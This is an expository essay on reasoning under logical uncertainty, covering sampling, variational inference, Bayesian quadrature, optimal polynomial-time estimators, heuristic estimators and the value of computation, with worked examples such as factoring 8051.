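The three states in which the pavement is wet have probabilities 0.12 (rain and sprinkler), 0.18 (rain alone) and 0.28 (sprinkler alone). A program that is at "rain alone" and picks "sprinkler alone" always moves. In the other direction, it moves with probability 0.18/0.28, or about 0.64. In the long run it spends 21%, 31% and 48% of its time in the three states, so it is raining 52% of the time, which is the correct probability of rain given wet pavement. The program never needs P(wet) = 0.58, because it uses only ratios of the states' probabilities, in which P(wet) cancels. This is a great advantage because the probability of the observation is usually the sum that is too long to compute.

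Blei and colleagues note that the samples become exact as the length of the run approaches infinity. Nobody can run a program forever, and it may be hard to tell whether a finite run was long enough.

Suppose two fair coins control a lamp, which lights when they differ but has a one-in-a-million chance of doing the opposite. If the lamp is lit, the coins almost certainly landed heads–tails or tails–heads, with equal probability. A common kind of program estimates such probabilities by redrawing one coin at a time, given the other coin and the lamp. Once it reaches heads–tails, it leaves only about once in a million redraws, because it must pass through a state where the coins match and the lamp is faulty. The first coin will therefore almost certainly be heads in all of the next 1,000 samples. A user who judges the error by how much the samples vary will think there is none, although the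 true probability of heads is one half.

With two coins, starting several programs in random states would expose the problem. But in a model with hundreds of variables, all the starting points may miss the important states.

For factoring, the program can't start, because the only state that fits the observation is the answer. One could let it visit wrong pairs and favour those whose product is close to the announced number, but a close product is no sign that either prime is a factor. For almost any prime of the right size, there is a second prime that brings the product very close. With 300-digit primes, the first 295 or so digits will typically match.

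### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the random runs with a search for the best simple approximation. The statistician chooses a family of simple distributions and looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(z) log [q(z)/p(z)]

where the sum runs over the hidden states z. It is zero when q and p are the same, and infinite if q gives any probability to a state that p rules out.

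The program can't compute this directly either, since p depends on the probability of the observation. It uses the identity

log P(observation) = KL(q‖p) + ELBO(q)

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is the average under q of log P(z, observation) − log q(z), and computing it requires only the forward model. The ELBO and the divergence of q from the posterior add up to log P(observation), which is fixed, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount.

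A popular family of distributions treats all the hidden variables as independent, which works badly for the wet pavement. If q leaves both rain and sprinkler uncertain, it gives some probability to "no rain, sprinkler off". A wet pavement rules out that combination, so the divergence is infinite. The program therefore has to make one of the two causes certain, and choosing the sprinkler gives the smallest divergence.

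| | Exact posterior | Best independent approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.517 | 0.3 |
| Sprinkler on | 0.690 | 1 |
| Both | 0.207 | 0.3 |

The ELBO of this approximation is log 0.4, or about −0.92, while log P(wet) is log 0.58, or about −0.54. The gap of 0.37 is the approximation's divergence from the true posterior. But the user sees only the −0.92. Knowing the gap as well would give them log P(wet), which the method was meant to avoid computing.

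Most models are less rigid than this one, but approximations to them can make similar errors. Blei and colleagues report that variational inference generally makes the posterior look narrower than it is. A figure in *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) shows the approximation settling on one of two peaks and missing the other, much as the sampler did with the coins. For many purposes this may not matter. Blei and colleagues suggest variational inference for fitting a model of a billion documents to serve search results, and Markov chain Monte Carlo for a small data set that took 20 years to collect. They also note that several studies found variational inference did not reduce accuracy in predicting new data.

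In factoring, the evidence lower bound (ELBO) is minus infinity for every approximating distribution q that gives any probability to a wrong pair of factors. The search can't improve step by step, because all the candidates except the answer score equally badly.

Dagum and Luby's theorem shows that no method can repair these failures in every model. The engineering view is therefore reasonable wherever experience shows that a method works, but the user may still not know how much to trust an answer.

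### A probability for the value of an integral

Researchers in probabilistic numerics address that question directly by assigning Bayesian probabilities to the results of deterministic calculations. Oates and Sullivan (2019), in *A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics*, highlight the pioneering work of Sul'din and Larkin in the 1960s. The statistician Persi Diaconis revived the idea in 1988 and traced it back to Henri Poincaré. Anthony O'Hagan developed it for integrals soon afterwards.

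Hennig and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the function f(x) = exp(−sin²(3x) − x²). A computer can evaluate f at any point in nanoseconds, but its integral has no simple formula, so a reasoner who knows the function exactly is still uncertain about the integral. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the function as "random simply because it is unknown".

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) sets out the method in four steps: choose a prior over functions, evaluate the function at some points, condition on the values, and estimate the integral from the posterior. With a simple prior, one can do all four steps by hand.

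Suppose f is an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, with f(0) = 0, and the prior over f is Brownian motion, a mathematical model of a jittery random path. The change in f over a stretch of length h is then normally distributed with mean 0 and variance h, and changes over separate stretches are independent. The integral of f over the whole interval has mean 0 and variance 1/3, so its standard deviation is about 0.58.

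Now the reasoner computes f at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. Between two neighbouring points, the expected path is the straight line that joins them. The expected area under the curve is therefore the area under a series of straight lines, which is the trapezoidal rule. The path's deviations from these lines supply the remaining uncertainty. In an interval of length h, the deviations at distances s and t from the left end have covariance

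min(s, t) − st/h

Integrating this over both s and t gives the variance of the area for that interval:

h³/3 − h³/4 = h³/12

The deviations in different intervals are independent, so their variances add. With n intervals of length 1/n, the total variance is n × 1/(12n³) = 1/(12n²). For ten intervals, the standard deviation is 0.029, a twentieth of what it was before the reasoner computed any values.

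The standard deviation of 0.029 can be much larger or much smaller than the actual error, depending on the function. If f(x) = x², the trapezoidal rule gives 0.335 and the true integral is 0.3333, so the standard deviation is about 17 times the error of 0.0017. If f(x) = sin²(10πx), the function is zero at every point the reasoner checks, so the rule gives 0, but the true integral is 0.5. That error is about 17 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the prior.

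The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.029 whatever values the reasoner finds. The general formulas in *Bayesian Numerical Integration with Neural Networks* (2023) show that, with a normal prior of this kind, the posterior variance depends on where one evaluates the function, not on the results. The usual remedy is to estimate the prior's scale from the observed jumps. For x², this lowers the standard deviation to 0.011, which is closer to the real error. For sin²(10πx), the jumps are all zero, so the standard deviation falls to zero and the reasoner becomes certain of a wrong answer.

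### What the smoothness assumption buys

Hennig and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared a prior close to Brownian motion with one that assumes very smooth curves. On the smooth function above, the second prior's estimates converged much faster, and their error bars shrank roughly in line with the real error. On a jagged function, its estimates were inefficient and strongly overconfident. The 2026 review *Bayesian Quadrature* still describes choosing the prior in practice as a general challenge.

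A good prior can greatly reduce the number of evaluations needed. To make its error ten times smaller, ordinary sampling needs about 100 times as many evaluations, while the Brownian calculation needs ten times as many. Hennig and colleagues also tested a 19-variable integral based on simulated measurements of a star with two planets. This integral was the denominator of Bayes' rule, the quantity that makes posteriors hard to compute. An algorithm that assumed a smooth, positive function and chose its own evaluation points reached a given precision in much less time than two sampling methods. A simpler Bayesian algorithm that reused the sampler's points did only about as well as the sampler, which suggests that much of the gain came from choosing where to evaluate the function.

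In Garber's terms, probabilistic numerics is a hand-held calculator. The reasoner knows the formula for f, which determines the integral, but enters only a few computed values and some general assumptions about the curve. This can leave out useful information. Hennig and colleagues point out that a computer could examine the program for f to check, for example, how many times the function is differentiable, and then choose a suitable prior.

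O'Hagan warned that the problem could end in "infinite regress" if the prior leads to new integrals that are just as hard, as happened to the engineer with the dial. A prior whose integrals have exact formulas, such as Brownian motion in the example above, avoids this. If such a prior is normal, conditioning on function values takes only linear algebra. Researchers have built on this to track numerical error through longer calculations. *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2017) develops the theory for chains in which one method's output feeds the next, and *ProbNum* (2021) presents a software library with the same goal.

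The method works because even a jittery path can't move far over a short distance, so each value gives information about the values nearby. Trial division of 8051 lacks this link between nearby values.

| Divisor | 67 | 71 | 73 | 79 | 83 | 89 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 11 | 28 | 21 | 72 | 0 | 41 | 0 |

A reasoner who computed the remainders for 79 and 89 and drew a straight line between them would expect a remainder of about 60 for 83, and so would miss that 83 is a factor.

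Numbers have statistical regularities. Hennig and colleagues mention a theorem of Paul Erdős and Mark Kac, by which the number of distinct prime factors of a large integer roughly follows a normal distribution. That helps in analysing factoring algorithms, but it doesn't identify the factors of a given number. If someone found a prior under which a few thousand quick tests moved most of the credence to the true factors of a large number, and conditioning on the results was also quick, they would have found a fast way to factor. So such a prior can exist only if there is a fast way to factor.

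### Learning the inverse from examples

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict hidden values from observed ones. The statistician runs the model forwards many times, records both sets of values, and adjusts the network until it predicts the hidden values well. Every run is used in training, and the trained network can process new observations almost instantly. Variational inference leads to a similar idea. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the best approximate posterior as a function of the observation, and a network can learn that function instead of starting a new search each time.

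The usual score is the average of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the network assigned to the true hidden value. The exact posterior achieves the lowest possible average. For rain given a wet pavement, that minimum is just under 1 bit, because the posterior is close to even odds. When the task is to recover two-digit primes from their product, the exact posterior scores 0 bits, and a network that ignored the product would score log₂ 210, or about 7.7 bits. Anyone can measure a network's score on fresh runs of the model and, when the best possible score is known, as it is here, subtract that to find the network's average shortfall.

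This gives a meaning to the credences a reasoner held while factoring 8051. A network that used only the last digit of a product would learn to assign probability 0.6 to "one factor ends in 3, the other in 7" whenever the product ended in 1. A network that also used the remainder on division by 4 would assign 15/27 for products that share both features with 8051. These are the best possible predictions from those features, averaged over all the products that share them.

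### What a bounded observer can learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, developed a theory of what predictors with limited computing power can get out of data. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data when the program supplies the probabilities. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that a bounded observer can learn. The second is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

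A program can stretch a secret 256-bit number into a million random-looking bits. In Shannon's information theory, which ignores limits on computation, the output contains at most 256 bits of uncertainty. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is cryptographically secure, its output has almost as much entropy as a million coin tosses for observers with a realistic time limit. The output's epiplexity, or learnable structure, is close to constant, so these observers can learn almost nothing from it.

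They also prove that an efficient observer can find it harder to predict a function's input from its output than the reverse. Let X be n random bits and Y = f(X), where f is a one-way function that only rearranges the possible strings. For an observer with unlimited computation, predicting X and then Y takes n bits in total, as does predicting Y and then X. For an efficient observer, predicting Y first takes more bits, and the difference eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. If an efficient model, given Y, assigned the true X a reasonable probability, sampling from it would invert f too often for f to be one-way.

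If such functions exist, an efficient model that predicts well in the forward direction must violate Bayes' theorem, even if the model has only one short equation. For at least one input, the probability it gives to the pair in one order exceeds the probability it gives in the other order by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of n. The model could avoid this by deriving its backward predictions from its forward ones, but that calculation would take too long.

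### Recovering hidden inputs

Finzi and colleagues tested how far trained networks can work backwards. Most experiments use a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. One of the 256 possible rules, rule 30, produces rows that look random and is believed to be hard to reverse.

In one experiment, a network predicted either the result of eight steps of rule 30 from the starting row or the starting row from the result. It reached the theoretical limit in the forward direction but fell short of it in reverse.

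In another experiment, the network saw a row of 32 cells with the first h hidden, where h ranged from 0 to 5. It then had to predict the row after four steps, one cell at a time. There are 2ʰ ways to fill in the hidden cells, so the best possible score for the whole row is about h bits. The networks reached it for every h, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. Finzi and colleagues say this fits a strategy of trying all 2ʰ possibilities and dropping those that disagree with the output cells as they appear. There are 32 possibilities with 5 hidden cells, and there would be about 4 billion if all 32 cells were hidden. So the networks learned to infer the hidden cells, but apparently by much the same enumeration that makes the engineer's dial slow.

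A different hidden variable was much easier to recover. The networks received a sequence of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, in which the probability of each symbol depended on the one before, and a table of these probabilities with the entries for some symbols removed. They learned to use the entries they had and to estimate the missing ones by counting what followed each symbol in the sequence. Their final score matched the theoretical optimum. Each symbol occurs about 64 times in a typical sequence, so evidence about the missing entries builds up gradually. In rule 30, by contrast, the effect of a single hidden cell on the output can be impossible to interpret without considering the other hidden cells.

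Limited computing power can also affect forward prediction. The team asked networks for the result of 64 steps of rule 54, which produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. Some networks gave only the final row, while others also wrote out intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as they apparently learned more about how the patterns behave. Above a certain amount of computing power, the networks that wrote out the steps did better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because those networks had learned the short rule itself. An engineer who can't trace a ball past every lever could similarly learn how balls tend to behave in such machines.

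The measured values of epiplexity are rough. The search could cover only neural networks, not all programs, and the two methods for estimating a network's information content often differ several-fold, although they mostly rank data sets alike. A follow-up paper, *Compositional Objectives* (2026), adds that neither method provides a low-compute signal for use during training. The experiment with hidden cells depends less on these estimates, because its main results are prediction scores and the compute used in training.

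### A single unfinished calculation

Scores and entropies are averages over many cases, which makes them hard to apply to one fixed fact. If the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is 7, for example, the program "print 7" is short, runs at once and predicts the digit perfectly, so the digit is almost entirely predictable by Finzi and colleagues' definition. The definition uses the best program that exists, even if nobody can tell which one it is. A reasoner who hasn't computed the digit has ten such programs, one for each possible digit, and no way to choose between them.

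The reasoner can instead treat the digit as one of many. A network trained on the known digits of pi would presumably assign about 10% to each possible value, and its user could check that it does equally well on known digits outside the training set. But nobody can check it at the 10¹⁰⁰th place, so trusting the 10% there means believing that uncomputed digits are like the computed ones, which is itself a belief about unfinished mathematics. Someone who estimates an integral from ten evaluations of a function makes a similar assumption about the rest of the curve.

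For most statistical work this is a minor worry, because the statistician can generate as many similar cases as they like and measure how often the method is wrong. The approximate methods then give the engineer the usable credences they asked for, with far less computation and often with a known average error. They help much less with a claim that belongs to no obvious class of similar cases, or to several.

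Setting 412 of the dial belongs to several classes of settings. If 600 of the 1,000 settings that the engineer traced went left, a credence of 0.6 that setting 412 goes left is reasonable. A network trained on the positions of the levers might give 0.8. A second network with the same average score might give 0.3, because the two networks make mistakes on different settings. Their scores give the engineer no reason to prefer either one for setting 412. To combine the two estimates with Bayes' rule, the engineer would already need credences about how each network goes wrong.

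## Can good estimates be had with little computing time?

The engineer's two networks give credences of 0.8 and 0.3 for the same setting of the dial, although their average scores are equal. If they disagree this much about many settings, neither is as good as it could be. Suppose the score is the squared error, meaning the square of the gap between the credence and the truth (1 if the ball goes left, 0 if it goes right). If the ball goes left, the networks' errors are 0.04 and 0.49, which average 0.265. A third method that always quotes the midpoint, here 0.55, has an error of only 0.2025. In general, for credences a and b and a truth value f,

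((a + b)/2 − f)² = ½(a − f)² + ½(b − f)² − ¼(a − b)²

The last term doesn't depend on the truth, so the midpoint gains 0.0625 wherever the networks differ by 0.5. Taking a midpoint takes almost no time, so if no quick method beats either of two quick methods, the two must nearly agree in most cases. Their shared answer can then reasonably be called the right credence for anyone with that much computing time.

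### The best that a quick method can do

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, turned this idea into a theory. The paper opens with an example in which a car passes with the number 7614829 on its plate, and a friend offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. The frequency of primes of that size, plus a quick check that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, gives a probability of about 22% that it is prime, so taking the bet, and betting on prime, looks good. But the number is 271 × 28,099, so the true probability is 0 and whoever takes the bet loses. Kosoy justifies an answer like 22% by the average error of the method over many questions of the same kind.

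A problem in this theory has two parts. One is a source of questions, which for each size k draws a question at random from some distribution. The other is a function f that gives the true answer to each question. A method P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of k and, for every other method Q that is equally limited,

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k)

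In the strictest version, the allowance ε(k) must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every higher power of 1/k. Some allowance is necessary because a rival could always store the answers to a few specific questions. Kosoy notes that the number plate example doesn't strictly fit the definition, since efficient tests for primes exist. Covering it would require a narrower definition of "quick".

Under various technical conditions, these estimates behave like probabilities. Among the questions to which an optimal estimator gives between 70% and 80%, the share whose answer is "yes" approaches that range. The estimates for two mutually exclusive claims add up to the estimate that either is true, and the estimates for claims that are independent in a suitable sense multiply to give the estimate that all are true. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average, as one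 would expect from the midpoint argument.

For some questions about factoring, a reasoner with limited time can do no noticeably better than always answering ½, assuming that multiplying primes is one-way. Suppose someone multiplies two large random primes, announces the product, and picks some positions at random in the binary form of the smaller prime. The product completely determines whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd. With 8051, the smaller prime is 83, or 1010011 in binary, and if the positions are the first, third and last, the number of 1s is odd. Kosoy proves that always answering ½ is optimal for questions of this form about the input of a one-to-one, one-way function, and under the assumption above the same argument applies to multiplying primes. A quick method with an average squared error noticeably below 0.25 could guess the answer noticeably better than chance,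 and cryptographers know how to use such guesses to find the whole prime.

Kosoy has two theorems showing that optimal estimators exist, both of which use a looser allowance for error. The first covers every problem, but lets the estimator consult a string of "advice" for each size, which contains the best short program for questions of that size. This advice may be impossible to compute. The second covers problems where one can quickly generate questions together with their answers, or at least unbiased estimates of the answers. Factoring qualifies because one can choose the primes first and then multiply them. The estimator generates a large sample, runs every program up to a certain length on it for a limited time, and uses the program with the smallest squared error. This is far too slow to use in practice, since even a limit of 40 bits allows about two trillion programs, but it shows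 that a best quick estimate exists without anyone having to prove what it is.

The theory does much worse with isolated facts. An example is the problem of deciding, for each k, whether the 10ᵏ-th digit of pi is a 7. There is only one question of each size, so for every k, either the program "always yes" or the program "always no" is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do almost as well as both programs at every size, so its error must tend to zero. A constant credence of 0.1 has an error of 0.01 or 0.81, so it isn't optimal. Unless there is a quick way to answer these questions almost without error, this problem has no optimal estimator that works without advice.

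Optimal estimators can also suppose that a false mathematical claim is true and assign well-defined probabilities to other claims, provided the falsehood is hard enough to detect. This gives a limited answer to Schwarz's doubts about such suppositions. It doesn't help with "suppose 678 × 987 were 669168", which anyone can refute by multiplying the last digits.

In 2023 Kosoy also sketched a formal language for stating hypotheses about computations. It builds complex hypotheses from simpler ones using a generalised form of automata (machines that move between states by fixed rules). Unlike the earlier theory, which concerns how good the resulting estimates are, the sketch concerns what a reasoner's hypotheses about an unfinished calculation could look like.

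### Independent until shown otherwise

Mathematicians often get a plausible estimate much more cheaply, without a population of similar questions or a search through programs. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study how they do it. All three were at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation that hopes to use such reasoning to understand neural networks. The main step is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection:

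E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near 10,000, about one number in nine is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, about one x in 85 starts a pair, so there should be about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved. It also wrongly predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1. One number in each such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only example. A reasoner who notices such a connection has to change the estimate. For twin primes, all the known corrections together raise the expected number by about 30%.

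Christiano and colleagues follow a longer series of corrections for one case of Fermat's last theorem, estimating how likely it is that two positive fourth powers add up to a fourth power.

| Consideration added | Estimated chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Independence only | 2.8% |
| There is no solution in which the larger number on the left is 6 | 2.3% |
| Multiplying a solution by a whole number gives another solution | 1.4% |
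| Both the sums and the fourth powers are commoner at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| A fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

No solution exists, so the last two corrections moved the estimate the wrong way even though both are valid. In the harder case of cubes, assuming independence implies that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has solutions, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which had a probability of about 5% under that assumption. The explanation is that solutions are connected by a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. With more work, one can show that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate drops from 1 to 0. A heuristic probability of 1 therefore does not account for connections that nobody has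 noticed yet.

Other fields use similar shortcuts. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions Marc Mézard and Riccardo Zecchina's heuristic analysis of random satisfiability puzzles, and estimates of how often certain patterns appear in Conway's Game of Life. Christiano and colleagues give an example from cryptography. They ask whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, produces all zeros. If the outputs behave like independent coin tosses, the probability that at least one input does is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Nobody could estimate this by sampling, because it would take around 2²⁵⁶ trials to expect a single success.

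### A circuit with a shared input

Logic circuits are the simplest place to study the method. Let x, y and z be three fair coin tosses, each true or false, and consider

(x and y) xor (y and z)

where "xor" means that exactly one of the two parts is true. Each part is true with probability ¼. If the parts are independent, the probability that exactly one is true is

¼ × ¾ + ¾ × ¼ = 3/8

But both parts contain y, so they are not independent. Both are true when all three letters are true, which has probability 1/8, whereas independence gives 1/16. Using 1/8, the probability that exactly one part is true is ¼ + ¼ − 2 × 1/8 = ¼. This is exact, since the expression is true only when y is true and x and z differ.

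Going through a circuit gate by gate in this way is very fast, however large the circuit, but the answer can be badly wrong. The earlier satisfiability puzzle had three clauses, each true with probability ¾. Treating the clauses as independent gives the whole formula a probability of 27/64, or about 0.42, when the true probability is 0.25. The same method would give a probability above zero even for a puzzle with no solution.

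Christiano and colleagues want a program that could make such corrections in general. They call it a heuristic estimator. It would take a quantity and any set of arguments about it and return a best guess, whereas a program that checks proofs gives no verdict until it receives a valid one. They list six properties that it should have:

- A known constant gets its own value as the estimate.
- The estimate for aX + bY is a times the estimate for X plus b times the estimate for Y.
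- If there is a proof that X is at least 0, some corresponding argument keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument suggests that X and Y are related, the estimate for XY is the product of their separate estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and it is easy to find plausible rules that lack at least one. One such rule is to guess the midpoint of whatever range someone has proved. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint rule gives ½ to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the products themselves add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the rest are 0.

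Their best attempt tracks correlations among groups of variables and assumes that any correlation it isn't told about is zero. For three variables this means estimating

E[XYZ] ≈ E[XY]E[Z] + E[XZ]E[Y] + E[YZ]E[X] − 2E[X]E[Y]E[Z]

Suppose three events each have probability 0.4, and any two of them happen together with probability 0.08. These probabilities are consistent with each other, but the formula then gives 3 × 0.08 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.4³ = −0.032 for the probability that all three happen. Christiano and colleagues report that their estimator often returns impossible values like this, and they consider the estimator inadequate.

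*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimates were predictably 10% low, it should already have raised them. This requirement seems hard to dispute, but the paper finds obstacles to building an estimator that is accurate on average, even for two specific kinds of problem.

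### Estimating outputs that sampling never sees

Some methods that use the presumption of independence work without a general theory. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested one of them on small language models, which read a passage and pick the next token (a word or part of a word). The task was to estimate how likely a model is to pick a particular token when its input comes from a known distribution. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running the model on about four billion inputs. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities. Plain sampling is almost useless here, since even a token with a probability of one in 100,000 has about an even chance of never appearing in that many runs.

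Two of the methods, GLD and QLD, extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. GLD fits a bell curve to the gap between the rare token's score and the highest score. QLD splits the internal activity into two parts that it assumes are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, so 65,536 runs yield about four billion artificial ones. Two further methods, ITGIS and MHIS, use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the rare token more likely, then give those inputs less weight to correct for the search. The table shows average errors (lower is better) for two of the models over eight kinds of input, such as English text and hexadecimal characters.

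| Method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| GLD (bell curve) | 5.77 | 6.12 |
| QLD (independent parts) | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| ITGIS (importance sampling) | 2.22 | 3.23 |
| MHIS (importance sampling) | 3.29 | 3.16 |

Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best overall. The presumption of independence helped, but how much it helped depended on the input. Wu and Hilton found that QLD beat ITGIS for both models on the kind of input labelled "colon". On hexadecimal characters in the second model, QLD's error was 7.65, hardly better than the 8.05 for a constant guess, while MHIS's error was 1.99. Presumably the two parts of the model's activity were far from independent there, and a user could not have learned this from the method itself.

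### Does every coincidence have an explanation?

A heuristic estimator can succeed only if mathematical patterns have reasons for it to find. If some patterns held by pure luck, no argument would make them look likely. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of Pafnuty Chebyshev's 1853 observation that primes leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than those leaving a remainder of 1. Mathematicians now understand roughly why, although the proof still depends on strong unproved forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

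Christiano and colleagues tried to judge how often such explanations are available. They sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard they can't check how often equally convincing arguments support false claims.

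In early 2025 the centre proposed a version precise enough to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which shuffle strings of bits so that no two inputs give the same output. For a circuit on strings of 3n bits, a success is an input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in 10 zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so a random circuit should have about 1,000 successes and is extremely unlikely to have none. The conjecture is that some efficient checking program accepts at least one reasonably short explanation for every circuit with no successes, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, since the program may wrongly accept some circuits that do have successes.

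The conjecture assumes that random circuits almost never lack successes. Hilton thinks this very likely, and says that the centre would have to abandon the conjecture if the assumption turned out to be false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that the conjecture and another plausible assumption together imply a stronger form. If every claim of the form "no such input exists" had a short proof, the checking program could require that proof, and the conjecture would hold. Refuting the conjecture would therefore show that some of these claims have no short proof, which would prove that P ≠ NP. For this reason, a refutation should not be expected soon, even if the conjecture is false.

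The wider programme has moved towards a more modest target. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, it now aims to predict a neural network's outputs by reasoning about its structure, with a guarantee of being at least as accurate as sampling. This is easier to test than the original six properties, because researchers can compare the two methods on the same network. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes guarantees of this general kind by Wu and colleagues, but these guarantees apply to simple networks with random weights. For trained language models, the paper uses adaptive sampling, which concentrates on the internal states that lead to the rare event.

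Trained networks are harder partly because they have absorbed many facts about the world. An explanation of such a network has to store some of those facts one by one and derive others from a general rule, and it is unclear how to score explanations so that they balance the two correctly. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* offers the hopeful reply that a similar objection would seem to rule out ordinary training, which somehow learns both that apples and pears fall and that a general theory covers them. This is a reason to keep looking for a scoring rule, but it doesn't supply one. Opinion of the research is mixed. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a vocal critic who had spent about three months at the centre partially retracts earlier criticism, while in *Returning to ARC* the centre's returning executive director still calls the research "an ambitious bet".

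### Setting the prior on a product

The two-calculator example needed a starting credence of 0.5 that 678 × 987 is 669186, but did not explain where such numbers come from. To get one from Kosoy's theory, the reasoner has to specify a population of questions and a time limit. Each question might list, in random order, the product of two three-digit numbers and a false answer made by swapping the product's last two digits. With no time to calculate, the best credence for either answer is 0.5. With time to multiply the two numbers' last digits, the best credence for the correct answer is 1. If the source instead usually lists the correct answer first, even a reasoner who does no arithmetic should give the first answer a credence above 0.5.

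A heuristic estimator would start from the expression and whatever arguments the reasoner has found so far, so it would need no population. Without any arguments, it would presumably treat the two candidates alike. The observation about the last digits would then decide between them. Christiano and colleagues compare heuristic estimation to working forwards through a causal model to find the prior probability of an effect. They say sampling is more like observing later effects and updating on them.

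The difference matters more when the graph contains a second product, 678 × 988. Under Kosoy's theory, the reasoner would have to extend the population to pairs of related questions. A heuristic estimator would first treat the products as unrelated, then link them once someone pointed out that they differ by 678. A modeller does something similar when adding an arrow between two computation nodes. But no such estimator exists yet, so the modeller still has to judge which arguments to accept and how much each should change the credence.

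Setting 412 of the engineer's dial belongs to several populations, and in Kosoy's theory each has its own optimal credence. The engineer could instead get an estimate for this setting in particular by following the blueprints and treating the levers as independent wherever the exact path is too long to trace. If the engineer then noticed that two of the levers shared a spring, the estimate would have to change, and except in simple machines there is no general rule for how much.

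## When does logical uncertainty change what an agent should do?

The engineer needs an exact credence for setting 412 only when something depends on it, such as a bet or a decision about whether to spend another hour tracing levers. The engineer can then use logical uncertainty to estimate how much a calculation is worth.

### What a calculation is worth

Suppose someone offers the reasoner who is factoring 8051 a bet that pays $10 for correctly saying whether one of the two primes ends in 3 and the other in 7. The reasoner has used only the last digit of the product and has a credence of 0.6 in "yes". Answering "yes" immediately earns $6 on average, and factoring the number first earns $10 before costs. As with Savage's digit of pi, the calculation is worth the difference, so the reasoner should pay up to $4 for it. A logically omniscient reasoner would pay nothing for it. Under a theory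 that assumes omniscience, every calculation is therefore worth zero, so the theory can't be used to decide when to do one.

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, report that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz credits I. J. Good with bringing the cost of computation into the theory of rational choice, in a paper of 1952. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed a theory of metareasoning, which means reasoning about which calculations to do. In this theory, the net value of a calculation is

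(expected payoff of the best act after calculating) − (expected payoff of the best act now) − (cost)

To find the first term, the reasoner must estimate which credences it might end up with and how likely each is. *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989) defines the value of computation this way.

For 8051, the estimates come from the 50 pairs of two-digit primes whose product ends in 1. Dividing 8051 by 4 lowers the credence in "yes" to about 0.56, and the other possible remainder would have raised it to 15/23, or about 0.65. The reasoner says yes either way, so this division is worth nothing, even though it changes the credence. Dividing by 11 is worth 80 cents, because 11 is a factor in 4 of the 50 pairs, and a reasoner who discovered this would switch to "no" and win $10 instead of nothing. Dividing by 13 is worth nothing on its own, because finding that 13 was a factor would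 only confirm the "yes".

A sensible reasoner therefore tests primes that end in 1 or 9, says no as soon as one of them divides the product, and otherwise says yes. The table assumes that each division costs 50 cents and that the reasoner tests 11, 19, 31, 29, 41, 59, 61 and 79 in that order.

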